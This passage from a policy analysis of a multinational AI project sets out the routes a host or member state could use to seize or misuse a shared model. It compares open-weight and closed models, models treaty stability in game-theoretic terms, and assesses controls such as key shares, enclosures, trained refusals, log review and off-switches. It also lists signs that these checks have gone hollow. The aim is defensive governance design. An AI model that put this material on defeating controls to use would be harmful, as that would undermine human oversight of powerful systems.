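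One objection is that saboteurs need a target they can find and enough time to reach it. They would have both if the target were a huge training site under construction, but neither if it were a stolen model running on 64 chips in an unknown basement. The threat of sabotage is also hard to believe among allies, since Canada and New Zealand would not bomb data centres in Virginia. The off-switches in the Intelsat for AGI plan are a more credible version of the same idea, because the host would have agreed in advance to let the others disable its data centres.

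### Using another model

Route 7 eventually limited the gain from every improvement in the cost table. How much the founders gain by guarding one system therefore depends on how far it is ahead of the models a member can get elsewhere.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on 3 December 2026. For each downloadable model, he looked up its score on a combined index of AI tests, then found the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. The best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model at that time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

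The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

Other measures give somewhat different results. From January 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The difference in scores was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

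This limits how long a lock is useful. If a member can't open the shared model today, it can wait until someone publishes an equally good one. The useful delay is therefore

the shorter of the lock's delay and the model gap.

Suppose the enclosures and divided keys would hold for a year. If the shared model were about as good as the best closed models on sale, they would delay general uses by about three months and use for hacking by six or seven months. Making them hold for two years would not lengthen either delay.

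For some purposes, a member needn't wait at all. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes whose code was public but which users had not yet received. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A state that wanted to break into a port could start with such an attack on an employee's browser.

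The guard gives more protection when the member needs a better model than its target has. By the time a downloadable model catches up with today's shared model, the members will probably have a better one, which they can use to fix the weaknesses that the older one finds. A port whose defenders use the newest model may be safe from an attacker whose model is six months older. Designing a pathogen is different, because an older model may already be good enough and a software update can't protect the victims.

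The gap would also be larger if the joint project pulled well ahead of everyone else, as Forethought intends. The project's limit on large training runs would bind its members and the companies they control, but not a Chinese laboratory that chose to publish its weights. The founders should regularly measure the gap for each dangerous ability, because a single average could obscure the gap in the ability that matters.

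### Whether states would keep the agreement

So far the calculations have assumed that a member wants to cheat. Aarne and Petrie ask when cheating would be in a state's interest. In their model, two rival powers have agreed to limit AI development. If both keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one defects, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and they race. The winner gains a decisive technological lead, while the loser gets 0. If the race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or AI that nobody can control, both get 0.

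Defecting is a bad bet when

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the status quo and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement is then stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below

1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74.

They round this to 75%. Their main text says winning is worth *at least* 1.5 times the status quo, but the calculation in their appendix assumes *at most* 1.5. The appendix must be right, because defection becomes more attractive as the value of winning rises. It becomes less attractive as the risk of catastrophe rises, so their 10% figure for that risk is a minimum. If the risk were above about 33%, defection would be worse than the status quo even for a state that was certain to win any race that avoided catastrophe.

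The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised this to 10% because the respondents had allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate, and probably hadn't counted smaller disasters such as a war over AI.

The value of winning has much weaker support. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared little about anything beyond its present position would put the value near 1, while one that wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. If the value is 2 and everything else stays the same, the limit falls to

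1 / (2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56.

A first defector would then need only slightly better than even odds. At a value of 5, a 23% chance of winning would be enough for it to defect. The agreement could hold at a value of 2 if both sides thought the risk of catastrophe was about 33%, which would bring the limit back to 75%. So the reassuring result depends heavily on leaders being either fairly content with what they have or very afraid of a race.

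#### Verification and binding rules

The model also shows why Aarne and Petrie think verification may be more stable than binding rules. Suppose the first defector has a 55% chance of winning if the other side can respond at once, and an 80% chance if the other side's chips are still locked. With their values for winning and catastrophe, the expected value of defecting is

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 0.74 under verification, and

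1.5 × 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.08 under binding rules.

Only the second exceeds 1, so only the binding agreement would collapse. The 55% and 80% are illustrative, and the result could reverse if binding rules were very hard to defeat.

Verification has its own danger, because both sides would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement broke down, they could start a very fast and careless race the same day. In the model, this higher risk of catastrophe discourages defection and so makes verification look more stable, but any defection that did happen would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

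Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue instead that rules need to prevent violations, because AI could do so much harm that no later penalty would matter. The founders could combine the two approaches, using verification for large training runs and binding rules for access to the weights.

#### Applying the model to allies

A state that is ahead has less reason to join. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race from the start, joining would be worth 1 to it and racing would be worth 1.08. The others could make up the difference by offering it more than an equal share, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for a leader reluctant to join. The Intelsat for AGI plan does this by giving the United States 52% of the votes and half the computing power.

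Allies might also be less worried about losing to each other. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic and makes agreements look more stable. If losing to a friendly country were worth half as much as the status quo, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the first defector's limit would fall from 74% to about 61%. Friendship between the founders could therefore make them less careful about starting a race, although it would presumably also make them less eager to win one.

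The model is of little use for a member that wants one secret break-in and otherwise hopes to stay in the project, so a simpler calculation is more useful there. If losing its place in the project would hurt the member 20 times as much as the break-in would help it, it should hold back whenever the chance of discovery and expulsion is above 5%. New Zealand would have to take the threat of expulsion seriously, but the United States might not, because the other members would lose half their computing power by expelling it.

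### Which check to strengthen first

Someone judging an arrangement should repeat the cost and time calculations for each kind of member, because the cheapest routes differ.

**Against a host**, custody should come first. If the readable weights of a dangerous model are on the host's territory, the most useful change is to move them elsewhere or have an intrusion automatically erase the model's keys. Short licences come next, followed by separate suppliers under different legal systems. Stronger enclosures are worth buying once the host can no longer order someone to open them. In the cost table, this would mean making both seizure routes cost more than using another model, then spending no more on blocking them.

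For a member without sites, the trained refusal and the log reviews matter most, because its accounts are its easiest way in. Reviewers from other countries should read its requests quickly enough to suspend an operation while it is still under way.

The founders should first consider what the key can unlock, because any six members can decrypt the weights under the six-of-nine rule. Decryption would cost a single host $400 million, but it would cost six members acting together nothing. Their cost for Route 3 would therefore fall from $405 million to $5 million, for one break-in, which is less than the cost of using another model. Smaller groups would also save money. If each missing share costs $80 million, the Five Eyes partners would need only one more share, and Route 3 would cost them $85 million.

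Requiring more shares would help, but it would also let a smaller group block legitimate work. A better solution is to build the key devices so that they release the weights only to approved enclosures, whose rules can't change without all nine members' signatures. Six members could then run the model but couldn't take it away and retrain it. The model should also report unusual requests to all nine members, including those outside the coalition.

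#### Signs that a check has become nominal

A check can remain in the treaty long after it has stopped protecting anything. To test for this, a judge can remove the check from the calculations and see what changes. In the cost table, removing the enclosures would lower the protection against a year of large-scale use from $360 million to $320 million, but would not change the protection against the single break-in. The enclosures therefore still add some protection. The judge should repeat the test after every important change, because a check that currently adds nothing may become important once the founders close an easier route.

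Some warning signs are visible without any calculation:

- The members approve every request within minutes, or nobody can remember the last refusal.
- Staff use the emergency override for ordinary work.
- The host keeps a complete spare key at the site for convenience.
- Logs reach the other members after the operations they describe are over.
- Inspectors have to announce their visits, or the host can choose who comes.
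- Nobody has used an off-switch in a drill since the last change of equipment.
- The developer has retrained the model since anyone last tested the refusal.
- The latest downloadable model can already do what the check is meant to prevent.

Drills are the best way to find the less obvious problems. The members could stage a seizure without warning the staff on duty, time how long each government took to answer, and compare the total with the latest estimate of the delay. If one government needed three days to find the official who held its key share, the others should count those three days in the response time until that government was faster in a later drill.
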